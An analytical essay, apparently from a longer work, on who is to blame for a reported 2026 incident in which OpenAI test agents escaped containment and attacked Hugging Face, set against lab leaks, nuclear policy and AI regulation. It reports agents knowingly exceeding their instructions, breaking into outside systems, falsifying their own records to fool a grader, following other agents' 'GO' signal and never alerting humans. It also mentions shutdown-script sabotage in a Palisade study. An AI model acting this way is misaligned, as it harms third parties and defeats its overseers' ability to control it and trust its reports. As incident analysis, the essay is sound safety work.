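OpenAI lists four behaviours: cheating to get a good score, persisting with tasks that seem impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. It found that some of these had become more common or more serious during a training run that contributed to the main model. It calls the combination of these factors in July "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

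The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices, including misleading the public about safety, and of creating a public nuisance. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant and changes to OpenAI's conduct. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

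The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). These incidents may not all have been cyberattacks, and a company that searches its logs thoroughly will find more cases than one that doesn't.

To avoid hindsight bias, we should judge what OpenAI could have foreseen by what it knew before the attack. By 27 June its staff knew that agents in this test were communicating and had got into systems they were not supposed to use, which was enough to expect further escapes. It was harder to predict that hundreds of agents would jointly attack another company, although the attorney general pointed out, according to CBS News, that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. California seems to be right that the escape was foreseeable, and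 it has a reasonable case that the attack was too.

There is less evidence about culture. Staff might have let the June test continue because they felt pressure to move fast, misunderstood what they were seeing, or didn't know who had the authority to stop it. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can halt a run, which is consistent with any of these explanations. Staff messages from that week would help to distinguish between them, and the lawsuit may make some of those messages public.

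The parties also disagree about how OpenAI found out. According to the state, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. According to OpenAI's report, its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and it then contacted Hugging Face and connected the alert to the attack on 20 July. This difference matters little to the case against OpenAI, because Hugging Face had locked the agents out six days before the alert.

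### What the agents wanted

Early reports suggested a fairly innocent motive. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test and may not have regarded this as cheating.

Wijk and colleagues found otherwise when they had an AI model analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Ninety-seven hoped to learn about the scoring system or gain access to it, and 89 hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scoring system seemed to be the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions for about 30. The two motives often overlapped, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely.

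Many agents also recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it," and carried on. A few agents refused to take part, but more than 90% of those already established on the message board soon joined in. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none did.

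OpenAI's report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. For assigning blame, it matters far more that the agents knew they had no permission than whether they were after the answers or the marking scheme. Their knowledge makes the attack a case of misalignment and not just a misunderstanding.

### What the outside investigators could not examine

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

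1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did this change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The inquiry did not cover three others that METR had earlier proposed for inquiries of this kind: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected. These three are the most useful for predicting the next incident. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation, so the findings cannot confirm OpenAI's explanation of the training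 or test California's claim about the company's culture.

Even within those limits, the investigators depended on what OpenAI gave them. They spent six days at the company over three visits. On the first two, their records covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third, they received a nearly complete set of about 1,300 transcripts and only then discovered that some agents had falsified entries in their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained such entries. The falsified entries they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic grader, but the investigators could not rule out subtler changes.

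Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught them.

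OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it provided free use of its models worth roughly $400,000. It could remove non-public information from the published report and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators stated that, apart from the removals they disclosed, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. In a footnote, they acknowledged that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies. They had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

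One online critic complained that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The critic wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the NTSB, guaranteed by law if necessary. The criticism seems fair about the choice of questions, none of which concerned OpenAI's managers, but it is less convincing about the answers, which reflected worse on OpenAI's models than the early press reports had.

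### Would a different model, setting or company have prevented it?

The substitution test gives three comparisons here, and the evidence for each is incomplete.

| Change | What is documented | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, stricter containment | Blocking the known weaknesses in early July kept the agents off the internet only briefly | Complete isolation, or monitoring that staff acted on, would have prevented the attack |
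| Same containment, better-behaved model | Some agents refused to join, and different instructions made break-ins much rarer in a later test | A model trained without the bad habits would have kept to its task |
| Another developer in OpenAI's place | Anthropic and Meta have also reported break-ins by their AI systems | Another company would have stopped testing after the June alert |

The repairs in early July were a rough test of stricter containment, and they failed because the agents found new weaknesses in the rebuilt service. Cutting off every route to the internet would almost certainly have protected Hugging Face. But OpenAI thought it had already restricted those routes, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

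OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It concluded this by running the system on records of the incident, after improving the system with the benefit of hindsight. An alert helps only if someone then stops the test, and nobody did after the June alert.

The best evidence for the better-behaved model is an experiment OpenAI ran afterwards. OpenAI measured how often a model broke into outside systems during ExploitGym, then gave the model the instructions and supporting software that its customers' agents normally have. The rate fell to less than 1% of its previous level. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI does not name the model it tested.

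Making each agent a hundred times less likely to start a break-in might not be enough when thousands run at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 agents each have a 1% chance of starting one, so we would expect about 100 to do so. If the chance falls to 0.01% and the agents act independently, there is still a 63% probability that at least one will. In July a single agent's discovery was often enough, because hundreds of others copied it from the message board.

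The test itself, ExploitGym, was another cause. Its 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them might well have prevented the attack, but it would not have made the model safe, because customers will also give it impossible tasks.

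There is less evidence about what another developer would have done. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, so OpenAI's agents are not the only ones to do this. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups treat loss of control as an industry problem and sue Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX alongside OpenAI. But other companies' smaller break-ins do not show that those companies would have ignored the same warnings. Nobody has made a proper comparison by giving OpenAI's model and test to another company's staff.

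The comparisons also treat the model and its containment as separate, although the containment probably affected the model. According to OpenAI's report, the July agents' model had been trained during the period when agents had both a message board and unintended internet access. Poor containment in May could therefore have helped produce the model that broke out in July.

The answer depends on when the careful developer takes over, as it did at Fukushima. A developer that took over in early May could have secured the training environment and perhaps ended up with a different model. One that took over on 27 June could have stopped the test. One that took over on 7 July would have inherited the model and had to rely on containment or cancel the test. The attack is probably similar to the case of the boiler valve that needed cleaning every week, because either a better model or a more careful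 operator would have prevented it. The case against the operator is better documented than the case against the model, since OpenAI's staff had the chance to stop the test and let it continue.

### When the technology disobeys

Unlike a boiler, the July agents had instructions, and many understood that they were breaking them, so it is natural to compare them to disobedient employees. One agent hesitated, reasoning that nobody had asked it to harm outside systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission.

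If an employee broke into another company to get a better appraisal, we would blame the employee, and then ask whether the employer had supervised them properly. Employers hire people whose characters are already largely formed, but OpenAI had trained its model, and the training had sometimes rewarded the kind of conduct that later caused trouble. In one training exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, using a web page that had no way to set it. The agent took control of the computer to change the time and was rewarded for succeeding.

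A closer comparison is a firm whose bonus scheme encourages cheating. The American bank Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees for misconduct such as opening accounts that customers had not asked for. In 2017 an investigation by the bank's independent directors found that the root cause was its sales culture and how it managed performance. The employees had still done wrong, but replacing them without changing the targets would not have solved the problem.

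"The model was misaligned" is therefore an incomplete explanation, because it does not show whether the technology or the developer was responsible for the misalignment. The technology is at fault, in the narrow sense used here, if any competent developer using today's methods would have produced a model with the same habits. If another developer could have avoided those habits by checking its training tasks more carefully, the original developer's practices were at fault.

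OpenAI points out that acceptable and unacceptable shortcuts are hard to separate in training, because users sometimes want an agent to find an unexpected one. It is now adding rewards for agents that recognise a broken task and stop. If that works, it will suggest that developers could have prevented much of the problem, but the case for blaming the technology will be stronger if the same behaviour keeps returning.

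California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has rejected shifting the blame to the machines, according to the Bulgarian news report *Калифорния съди OpenAI*. That is sensible when deciding who should pay, because an AI model has no money and a fine can't deter it. But it doesn't settle whether the next developer will have the same trouble.

### Tracing the cause of an AI incident

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes of an agent's misbehaviour into three types. *System* factors include how developers trained the model and what safeguards they gave it. *Contextual* factors come from the situation, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. *Cognitive* factors are errors in the agent's processing, such as misunderstanding a request.

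In the Hugging Face attack, the training rewards and missing safeguards were system factors, and the impossible tasks and other agents' messages were contextual factors. The agents also made a cognitive error by falsely believing that a grader would check their methods. If they had known that it wouldn't, they could have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging Face.

The usual distinction between a mistake and misalignment is hard to apply here. A mistaken belief gave the agents a reason to keep going, but it doesn't explain why they were willing to break into another company. If OpenAI reran the test and told the agents how it would score them, they might not attack but could still be willing to do such things. An investigator should therefore rerun the test several times, changing one condition each time. One rerun could correct the belief about the grader, another could remove the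 message board, and a third could replace the impossible tasks with solvable ones.

Such investigations, sometimes called *model forensics*, can also clear a model of suspicion. Facebook researchers trained two chatbots to bargain with each other and rewarded them for good deals but not for writing proper English, so their English degenerated. The researchers changed the training because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, but in 2017 journalists reported that Facebook had shut the bots down after they invented a secret language.

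In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported that some models had sabotaged a script meant to shut them down while they were solving maths problems. This looked like self-preservation, but Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they added a clear instruction that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. Palisade later found that several newer models still sometimes interfered after explicit instructions not to, so a benign explanation for one model's behaviour may not hold for another.

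In both cases researchers could change the setup and see what happened. The main obstacle to doing this for the Hugging Face attack is that OpenAI has shut down the model most responsible. Keeping it out of ordinary use is prudent, but somebody should be able to rerun it under secure conditions. An explanation based only on the agents' written reasoning is weaker than one tested this way, because a model's account of its reasons may be incomplete, and here another AI did most of the reading.

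Reruns can show what triggers a behaviour, but finding its origin requires searching the training data, as METR has urged. OpenAI has done something similar and found rising rates of rule-breaking, which are consistent with its claim that training strengthened the behaviour. Confirming that claim would require training a comparable model without the faulty tasks and seeing whether it still breaks out.

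## If the operator was at fault, is the technology safe to keep?

If OpenAI's staff had stopped the test in June 2026, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened. It is tempting to conclude that AI agents are safe in more careful hands. People make much the same argument after most disasters:

1. A careful operator would have avoided the disaster.
2. Society can make every operator careful, and keep them careful.
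3. So it is enough to reform the operators, and there is no need to give up the technology.

A careful operator would have avoided almost any disaster, including those caused by things nobody should keep. Defenders of a technology tend to spend most of their effort on showing this about a particular disaster, but it doesn't establish that the technology is safe to keep. A careful enough family could store dynamite in its kitchen for years, but governments forbid it because, among millions of families, some would be careless.

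The argument therefore depends on the claim that society can make *every* operator careful. An inquiry into one disaster can do little to support that claim, and if anything the disaster is evidence against it, since society failed to make that operator careful.

### Ten laboratories

Suppose ten laboratories work with a dangerous virus. Nine are careful, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a serious escape. The tenth is careless and has a 1 in 100 chance. (These figures are invented.)

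The careless laboratory accounts for about 92% of the total risk. If the virus escapes, an inquiry will most likely trace the escape to that laboratory and rightly recommend closing it.

| Laboratories in operation | Chance of at least one serious escape in 50 years |
|---|---|
| Nine careful, one careless | 42% |
| Nine careful | 4.4% |
| 100 careful | 39% |
| 99 careful, one careless | 63% |

Closing the careless laboratory is worthwhile, but the other nine still have a combined 4.4% chance of an escape over 50 years. Whether that risk is tolerable depends on what escapes. Most people would accept it in return for useful research if an escape would kill a few herds of cattle. But if an escape would kill ten million people, the expected number of deaths from the nine careful laboratories over that period is 440,000.

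Reform may also convince people that the research is now safe and so lead more laboratories to take it up, and 100 careful laboratories are together almost as dangerous as the original ten. The regulator also has to find the careless laboratory before it has an accident, and even 50 years without one would not prove that a laboratory was careful.

### Escapes from real laboratories

The SARS epidemic ended in July 2003. Within a year, the virus had escaped from laboratories in three places. In September a student in Singapore working on West Nile virus caught SARS from a contaminated sample. In December a scientist at a military laboratory in Taiwan caught it while cleaning spilled waste. In the spring of 2004 staff at China's national virology institute in Beijing caught it, apparently from a batch of virus that someone had failed to kill properly. This time it spread outside the laboratory.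 Nine people fell ill, and the mother of an infected student died.

More careful operators would probably have prevented all three escapes. But the escapes happened under three governments, when every virologist knew how dangerous SARS was, and the warnings from Singapore and Taiwan did not prevent the one in Beijing, so it is hard to blame one bad laboratory. To estimate the rate of escapes, we would also need to count the laboratories that had none.

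The regulator was partly responsible when foot-and-mouth virus, which infects cattle and other livestock, escaped from a site at Pirbright in southern England in 2007. A government-funded institute shared the site with a vaccine company, Merial. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from old drains into the soil, and that vehicles from building work had carried it off the site. The disease reached eight farms. The institute, Merial and the agriculture ministry had known for years that the drains needed replacing, but had not found the money. The ministry regulated the site and also paid for much of its research.

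The most serious and most uncertain case is the return of an influenza strain in 1977. The strain had disappeared twenty years earlier, then came back in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. Flu viruses mutate constantly, yet this one was almost identical to strains from around 1950, so it had probably been kept in a freezer. Some scientists suspect a laboratory accident. In 2015 Michelle Rozo and Gigi Kwik Gronvall argued that a trial of a live vaccine was a likelier source. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because better containment prevents leaks but doesn't prevent a decision to inject people with a live virus.

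UnHerd's *China's stooges* (2025), an opinion piece, reports more than 300 known laboratory-acquired infections and 16 known escapes in the first 21 years of this century. The true number is presumably higher, since laboratories may not notice or report every infection. Most of these infections did not spread beyond the person who caught them, so the figures are much better evidence of how often laboratories have accidents than of how often those accidents cause epidemics.

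### From infections to pandemics

In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby, worried by experiments in which Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had made bird flu spread between ferrets, tried to estimate the chance that such work would start a pandemic. American high-containment laboratories had recorded four infections in about 2,000 combined years of work, or roughly 0.2% per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that one infection with such a flu virus would start a pandemic at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying this by the infection rate gives a pandemic risk of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per laboratory per year. Such a pandemic might kill from 20 million to more than a billion people, so they calculated an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did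 the work.

The range is very wide, and even the best-documented input is uncertain. The 0.2% rate is based on only four infections, so the true rate could easily be 0.05% or more than 0.4%. In addition, the laboratories in the records were mostly handling other pathogens.

Fouchier replied that his own laboratory had extra safeguards, such as sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff. He calculated that it would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, a risk at least three million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate.

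Much of the gap comes from the choice of operator. Lipsitch and Inglesby were describing an average high-containment laboratory, and Fouchier was describing his own. He may well be right that his is much safer than average, but the figure of 33 billion years is not credible. Even a one in a million chance that all the safeguards shared an unnoticed weakness would account for most of the estimated risk. And if he were right about his own laboratory, he would only have shown that a careful operator can avoid disaster, while other scientists could copy the experiment with fewer precautions.

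Whether to keep a technology also depends on its benefits. Defenders of this research say it shows which mutations to watch for in wild viruses, while Lipsitch and Inglesby thought safer experiments could provide most of the same benefits.

None of these estimates relied on COVID-19. Prospect's *Three years on, Covid lab leak theories aren't going away* notes that a preliminary World Health Organization report in 2022 did not rule out a laboratory leak, and later inquiries have not settled the virus's origin. Proof that it came from a laboratory would greatly strengthen the case for restrictions, but the research could be unsafe even if the virus came from an animal.

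### What the United States now forbids

In July 2026 the White House approved a policy that ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined as research that makes a pathogen more harmful in any of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society (United States Government, 2026). These include helping a pathogen spread, resist treatment or infect new species, and recreating an extinct one. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), reads the policy as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

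The policy combines two ways of assigning blame. The ban on the most dangerous experiments applies to the best laboratory in the country as well as the worst, so it treats the work as the hazard. The rules for research abroad depend on who is doing it. They bar American funding for any life sciences research in a "country of concern", and elsewhere require officials to check that the laboratory has adequate oversight. Experiments that might turn out to be dangerous fall in between. An independent body must review them before the government can fund them.

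Much still depends on the scientists, who must state in writing whether their proposals fall into a restricted category. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists say fall outside those categories. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the wording is too vague for scientists to know what the government will support. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to publish detailed guidance, and the government's earlier suspension of funding for potentially dangerous experiments continues until the new system is running.

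The largest gap is private research. The policy attaches conditions to federal money, so it only "strongly encourages" laboratories without such money to follow similar procedures. Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that no general federal law on laboratory safety carries enforceable penalties, though one programme controls the possession and use of listed pathogens. The law firm Jones Day (2026) noted in November that, according to the policy itself, stopping all such research would require legislation. In August NIH (2026) proposed extending its biosafety rules, which now cover genetic engineering, to all biological hazards, but as a funding agency it has limited power over researchers who don't want its money.

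### The cost of giving up too readily

A society can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a technology that was safer than its replacement. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's nuclear reactors. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011, it reversed that decision, shut the oldest reactors and set a date for closing the rest. The last three closed in April 2023.

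Merkel told parliament that Fukushima had changed her mind because even a highly developed country like Japan had been unable to control the risks safely. Her argument assumes that Japan had run its reactors well, but a country's wealth is a poor measure of that, and the nuclear industry had captured Japan's regulator. Germany's reactor safety commission had also found that German plants were better protected against floods and power failures than Fukushima had been.

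A better version of Merkel's argument is that if Japan, a rich and technically skilled country, could not keep its nuclear regulator independent, other countries may not manage it for decades either. Fukushima is then evidence that society cannot make every operator careful, even if a careful operator would have been safe. That is a good reason to worry about reactors, but it doesn't show whether the alternatives are worse.

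In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that mostly coal, gas and imported electricity had replaced the lost nuclear power, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. International health agencies have estimated that Chernobyl will eventually cause up to about 9,000 deaths in the most affected countries. To save lives on balance, the German closures would have had to prevent an accident of that size about every eight years.

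That comparison leaves out the evacuations and ruined farmland a nuclear accident causes, and the warming caused by burning coal. The exit's toll also depends on how much wind and solar power Germany would have built with its reactors still running. Supporters say the exit helped to build wind and solar, and if Germany would have built much less otherwise, the true toll was lower. But the new wind and solar farms could have replaced coal first. Closing working reactors before coal plants seems unlikely to have saved lives, unless a German meltdown was far more likely than the industry's record suggests.

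### When one careless operator is enough

Germany could make its decision alone, but one country's decision would not be enough for the technologies that the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, where a single careless or malicious user anywhere could cause a catastrophe. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no known way to put one back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

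Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. This difficulty has kept the number of operators small, and he thinks we were lucky.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world has no reliable way to solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as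 bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

On this view, the danger depends on both the technology and the institutions around it. A bomb that is easy to make would devastate one kind of society, but another might survive it. Bostrom distinguishes four ways the world could be vulnerable and considers whether greater caution by one actor would help.

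| What makes the technology dangerous | Bostrom's example | Would one actor's caution help? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy | The bomb made of glass, metal and a battery | Hardly at all |
| Powerful states gain from using it | A nuclear war that whoever strikes first would win | Perhaps not much |
| Many small harms add up | Global warming several times worse than ours | Hardly at all |
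| A hidden danger makes its use fatal | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Yes, unless careless actors follow |

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to use the easy bomb whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is at least 8,000 people, so a reform that made 99.9999% of people unwilling to use it would still fail. He guesses that halving the number of willing people would cut the risk from technologies of this kind by only 5% or 10%, because many of these technologies could cause their worst damage with very few users.

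Nick Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true. His suggested remedies are drastic. To prevent every misuse of a bomb that is easy to make, he imagines policing so thorough that everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. If this cost about $140 per person per year, the total would be less than 1% of world output. He says little about the drawbacks because he thinks they are already well known.

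They are serious, though, and one of them follows from his own argument. A government that watches everyone is also an operator of a dangerous technology, and somebody would have to keep it careful forever. The astronomer Ćirković adds, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, that repression may create the people Bostrom fears. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that we can locate the black balls and leave them in the urn. That would be far better than universal surveillance if it worked, but nobody has made such a map, and it might also help anyone who wanted a black ball.

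Bostrom thinks giving up technological progress in general is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but he supports slowing particular technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as systems for detecting outbreaks. Having the defence first helps even if a dangerous invention is inevitable.

### Accident, misuse and structure

People who write about catastrophic risks from AI often divide them into accidents, in which a system does something its makers did not want, and misuse, in which someone uses it to do harm. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger objects to both labels. He argues that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable when developers were taking an obvious risk, and that "misuse" suggests a villain when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In his view, most people are just somewhat selfish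 and will accept a small risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He thinks most of the existential risk from AI (the risk of extinction or something comparably bad) is "structural", like climate change.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the idea of structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They observed that discussions of accidents and misuse focus on the last step before the harm and on one person or company that could have acted differently. They argue that in many situations, changing one party's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. Similarly, after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than who set it off.

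The Uber crash in Arizona illustrates this. The engineers had disabled emergency braking partly because they feared that frequent braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the project. A more careful engineer might have left emergency braking enabled, but the next engineer would have faced the same pressure.

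Several AI researchers disagreed with Krueger in the comments. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or company did wrong. Steven Byrnes noted that President Carter's commission on the *accident* at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. He also wanted a word for harm that developers did not intend, because newcomers often assume that the only danger comes from people who intend harm. Others suggested "recklessness", but Rob Bensinger replied that developers who did not feel reckless would conclude that the warning did not apply to them, and that the word would draw attention away from the properties of the AI.

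Krueger called Shah's argument a good point and later explained that he mainly objected to treating accident and misuse as the only two options. He worried that people would think developers just needed to be more careful, and would overlook developers' incentives to be less careful.

The critics seem to be right about the word, and Krueger seems to be right about the two-way division. A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists the finer grades that lawyers already use. Someone may intend a harm, know it will happen, know it might happen, fail to foresee it when they should have, or have had no way of foreseeing it. Only the last is an innocent accident. But these grades describe a person's state of mind, and competition can push a developer from one grade to another without anyone noticing.

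*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* also argues that structure is a way of looking at any risk rather than a separate category of risks. If so, Krueger's question about what share of AI risk is structural makes little sense. A company can be reckless and also be under pressure from its rivals, just as a boiler can need weekly cleaning and also have a lazy crew.

### Choosing a remedy for AI

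*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates misaligned systems, harmful use, failures inside organisations and competitive deployment, and points out that these need not have the same causes or call for the same safeguards. The main remedies people were proposing for AI in 2026 assume different causes.

| Remedy | What it assumes | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
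| Licensing | Some developers can handle advanced AI safely and others cannot | If no developer yet knows how |
| Outside testing | Some models are dangerous, and testers can tell which | If models behave better in tests, or do damage before the tests are over |
| Deliberate pacing | Developers could be careful if competition gave them time | If the extra time brings no better safety methods, or a rival keeps racing |
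| General pause | Nobody can yet make the next models safe | If someone ignores it, or if the real problem was a few careless companies |

Pacing comes closest to Krueger's diagnosis. In a July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their request for a limit on all the companies makes sense if they thought one company could not safely slow down alone.

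Sienicki and Sienicki offer a simple way to express what pacing is for. They write the gap between what AI can do and what people can control as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where t is time. The gap widens whenever capabilities grow faster than control. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities so that control can catch up, while better testing and monitoring speed up the growth of control. Nobody has a common unit for the two quantities, so the formula cannot say how long to wait, and a widening gap does not by itself prove that control is inadequate.

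In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would combine several of the remedies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block a risky training run, which amounts to licensing each run instead of each company. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his proposal would have developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

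This combination is sensible if we don't know which cause matters most, because each part covers a case where another would fail. The wait is the hardest part to judge. If METR is right about how long investigations take, 90 days might be enough to understand one serious incident, but hardly enough to solve alignment in general.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". His suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford expensive tests more easily than a new rival can. But it is a reason to be careful about who designs and runs the tests, not to let developers do their own testing.

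A general pause makes most sense for someone who thinks that advanced AI would be dangerous in anybody's hands. Like Germany's nuclear exit, it would also sacrifice benefits, including any medical and scientific discoveries people would have made with the missing models. And it depends on everyone's compliance just as much as a promise to operate carefully does. Still, Krueger argues that countries would find it easier to agree never to build AI with general human-level abilities than to agree to build it only once it is safe. He has a point, because inspectors can more easily check whether a company is training a huge model than whether it is doing so carefully. Byrnes doubts that any such agreement could last forever. If he is right, somebody will eventually build these systems, and a pause would help only if people used the time to learn how to run them safely.
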